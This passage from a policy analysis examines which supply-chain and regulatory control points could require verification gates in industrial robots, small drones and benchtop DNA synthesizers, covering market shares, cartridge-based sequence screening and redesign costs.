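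At six gearboxes per arm, Laifual's 2025 sales would equip about 49,000 robots, or 8 percent of the world's new ones. An earlier draft on HKEX gives its capacity as 39,600 gearboxes a month, enough for 79,000 arms a year, and ranks it second among Chinese suppliers. Heavy arms need a stronger type of gearbox in their lower joints. Nabtesco specialises in that type, so Japan's hold on gearboxes for heavy arms may last longer.

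A gearbox seller would also have trouble telling who is building a robot. Mou (2026), in *Interact Analysis Examines Market Outlook for Gearboxes and Geared Motors*, puts robotics at 35 percent of precision gear revenue in 2025 and forecasts 46 percent for 2030. The rest of the gears go to makers of other machinery, any of whom could resell them.

Approving the finished robot looks easier, but governments would have to create the test, because neither Europe nor the United States requires independent approval for most factory robots. Few governments would need to take part. China took 59 percent of new robots in 2025, and the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together took about 22 percent. If every robot installed from 2027 to 2029 had a gate, about a third of the robots in use at the end of 2029 would have one, based on the federation's forecasts.

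### A small drone

Ready-made camera drones have a faster processor for video and navigation in addition to the five microcontrollers of a typical small drone. The cheapest models cost a few hundred dollars. By common estimates, the Chinese company DJI has 70 percent or more of the civilian market. That share alone gives a concentration index of 4,900, at least six times the figure for robots. Unit sales are uncertain because DJI is private, but consumers probably buy several million drones a year.

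DJI has already run something close to a proof gate. For years its drones would not take off near airports and other sensitive sites unless the pilot had permission from the company. In January 2025 DJI replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings and left the decision to the pilot. The check had covered most consumer drones in the country, but no law required it, so DJI was free to drop it.

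However, a builder does not need DJI. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, mostly from domestic assemblers, at a few hundred dollars each. The assemblers buy motors, batteries, frames and radios separately, many from hobby suppliers.

Production of drone motors and batteries is concentrated in China, but not in one firm. China makes around 90 percent of the strong magnets that go into small motors, and most lithium battery cells. In October 2024 Beijing sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, and cut it off from its battery supplier. Skydio rationed customers to one battery per drone and expected to have a new supplier the following spring. Beijing can therefore hurt a drone company it has identified, at least for some months. It would have much more trouble cutting off a buyer it has not identified, because the same kinds of battery and motor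 go into power tools, electric bicycles and model aircraft.

Ready-made drones are already subject to some approvals. In addition to its radio authorization, the United States requires most drones to broadcast an identity in flight, and the European Union requires a class label on most new consumer drones. A gate test could be added to the European class assessment without a new agency, but it would cover only drones submitted for assessment.

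### A benchtop DNA synthesizer

A DNA synthesizer builds strands of DNA with a sequence that the user specifies. Benchtop models let a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it from a specialist company. A small computer inside the machine commands pumps, valves and heaters through microcontrollers.

The market for DNA synthesizers is tiny. Market Glass' *DNA Synthesizer* (2025), a commercial estimate and not a strong source, puts total sales at $322.5 million in 2024, about a fiftieth of the value of robot sales. It forecasts that benchtop sales will grow 17.9 percent a year to $549.8 million in 2030, which implies about $205 million in 2024. If the average price is $50,000 to $100,000, laboratories bought roughly 2,000 to 4,000 benchtop machines that year. Perhaps one or two dozen firms make them, many of them small, such as DNA Script in France and Kilobaser in Austria. Reliable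 market shares are hard to find.

Many newer DNA synthesizers take their reagents (the chemicals that build the strand) from cartridges designed for that machine. In *Towards Hardware-Governed Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, Srimokla and Petrie (2026) propose a control that uses these cartridges. In their design, the machine has the requested sequence screened against a database of hazardous ones, either by an outside service or on its own guarantee processor, an added chip like the one Ammann and Dalrymple proposed for AI hardware. It then sends the result to a regulator, which returns a signature. The pumps and valves run only if the machine has a valid signature for that sequence. Each single-use cartridge contains a secure element that lets the machine check that it is genuine.

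The signature shows only that a sequence passed a screening program, not that the DNA is harmless, and Srimokla and Petrie acknowledge that current screening has weaknesses. A microcontroller can verify the signature in a fraction of a second, which is negligible in a synthesis run that takes hours.

Laboratories might object to the regulator holding a record of every run, although the design sends only coded fingerprints of the sequences. For machines without a constant network connection, Srimokla and Petrie suggest storing a few expiring approvals in advance, each for one sequence. They also suggest requiring signatures from several regulators, so that one leaked key could not approve everything. Their design is preliminary and does not aim to stop states or people who build their own synthesizers.

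Manufacturers already have some weak US rules to follow. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* describes 2023 guidance from the US health department that recommends limiting access to authorised people, screening customers and sequences, and keeping records. A 2024 federal framework told makers of benchtop machines to screen purchase orders and assess whether customers were legitimate.

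Agencies were to enforce the framework by requiring scientists who spend federal life-science funds to buy from suppliers that follow it. The Center for Health Security's *List of Framework-Attesting Nucleic Acid Synthesis Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* names the companies that say they follow it. In May 2025, an executive order directed officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, which left laboratories unsure what they had to follow.

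According to Srimokla and Petrie, no rules other than export controls required screening for benchtop machines as of April 2026. They cite two proposals that could change this: the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, introduced in the US Senate in January 2026, and the Biotech Act, proposed by the European Commission in December 2025. Until such a law passes, a company that sells to private laboratories can largely decide how carefully to screen.

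*Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*, by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues for guidelines, incentives and in some cases regulation aimed at manufacturers. It recommends setting them while the new machines are only just reaching the market. Market Glass' sales forecast supports this. At its growth rate, laboratories will spend about 60 percent of their 2025–2030 benchtop budget from 2028 to 2030, so a rule that started in 2028 could still cover most of it.

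### The control points in order

Restricting chipmaking tools would not help with any of these machines. If each new robot contains ten microcontrollers, the world's new robots need about 6 million chips a year, which fit on fewer than 900 twelve-inch wafers. If a synthesizer contains twenty, a year's production needs about a dozen wafers. Any fab could make those quantities on old equipment.

Conditions set by foundries or by Arm would make certified chips easier to buy, but a builder of any of the three machines could leave the gate off or buy chips made in China.

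Microcontroller vendors have a somewhat better chance with robots than with drones or synthesizers. Large robot makers buy in quantity, need certified safety functions and dislike requalifying a drive, so Infineon or Renesas could make the gated chip the default. Drone builders can easily switch to compatible Chinese chips. A synthesizer maker might buy only a few thousand chips a year through a distributor, and the vendor may never learn what they are for.

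Tariffs and purchasing rules work better for synthesizers than for the other two machines. Universities and public institutes buy many synthesizers, often with government money, so one condition on research grants would cover those purchases. A similar rule for robots would miss the private factories that buy most of them. For drones, it would cover police, military and other public fleets.

Each cell in the table shows whether the control point could put a gate in the machine and whether it could keep ungated versions off the market.

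| Control point | Industrial robot | Small drone | Benchtop DNA synthesizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools, new and used | No / No | No / No | No / No |
| Foundries, design software and processor licences | Partly / No | Partly / No | Partly / No |
| Microcontroller vendors | Yes, outside China / No | Partly / No | Partly / No |
| Tariffs and purchasing rules | Partly / No | Public fleets only / No | Yes, in publicly funded laboratories / No |
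| Other parts | Partly, through gearboxes / Not for long | No / No | Yes, through cartridges / Mostly, for machines that need them |
| Approval of the finished machine | Yes / Mostly | Yes, if ready-made / No | Yes / Mostly, for new machines |

### Why the answers differ

The number of companies making a machine is a poor guide to how easily a government can control it. The drone market is more concentrated than the robot market (there are no usable figures for synthesizers), but drones are harder to control than robots because a newcomer can build an acceptable one from parts that shops sell for other purposes. A new robot maker needs accurate gearboxes and years of work on the software that coordinates the joints. A new synthesizer maker has to make the chemistry work reliably, and few customers would trust an unknown supplier's DNA.

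Consumables also give a regulator more lasting control than chips, because a laboratory has to keep ordering cartridges, whereas a chip vendor loses contact with a machine once it sells the chip. The regulator could require the manufacturer to stop supplying any machine whose gate no longer reports correctly. Printer makers have had trouble keeping rival cartridges off the market, but they have many millions of customers. A company copying synthesizer cartridges would have only a few thousand laboratories to sell to. Synthesizers already in use that don't need such cartridges would require a separate rule, such as registration or a buy-back.

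Cost supports the same conclusion, because a redesign would raise drone prices by a much larger share than synthesizer prices. Suppose a synthesizer maker sells 200 machines a year and spends $325,000 on a redesign, the average that the FAR Council assumes for removing a banned chip. That adds $1,625 to each machine in the first year, about 3 percent of a $50,000 price. For a small company selling 2,000 drones a year at $500 each, the same redesign would add $162.50 to each drone, nearly a third of the price. Exempting small drone makers would spare them this cost, but it would also exempt many of the firms whose customers most want an ungated machine.

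For robots, the main uncertainty is whether China would adopt approval rules. Rules in the other four large markets alone would protect factories there from intruders, since an ungated robot in Guangdong would not help someone attack a plant in Ohio, but they would do little for most of the world's new robots. If China adopted the same kind of rule, the rules would together reach four-fifths of new robots, and Chinese makers would have good reason to build one gated version for everyone.

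For drones, even China's participation would leave a large gap. Beijing could require gates in DJI's products and in flight controllers that Chinese firms sell separately, which would cover most of the open trade, but assemblers elsewhere could still program an ordinary microcontroller themselves. A government worried about purpose-built drones would do better to focus on detecting and stopping them in the air, and to justify the gate rule by the hijackings it would prevent.
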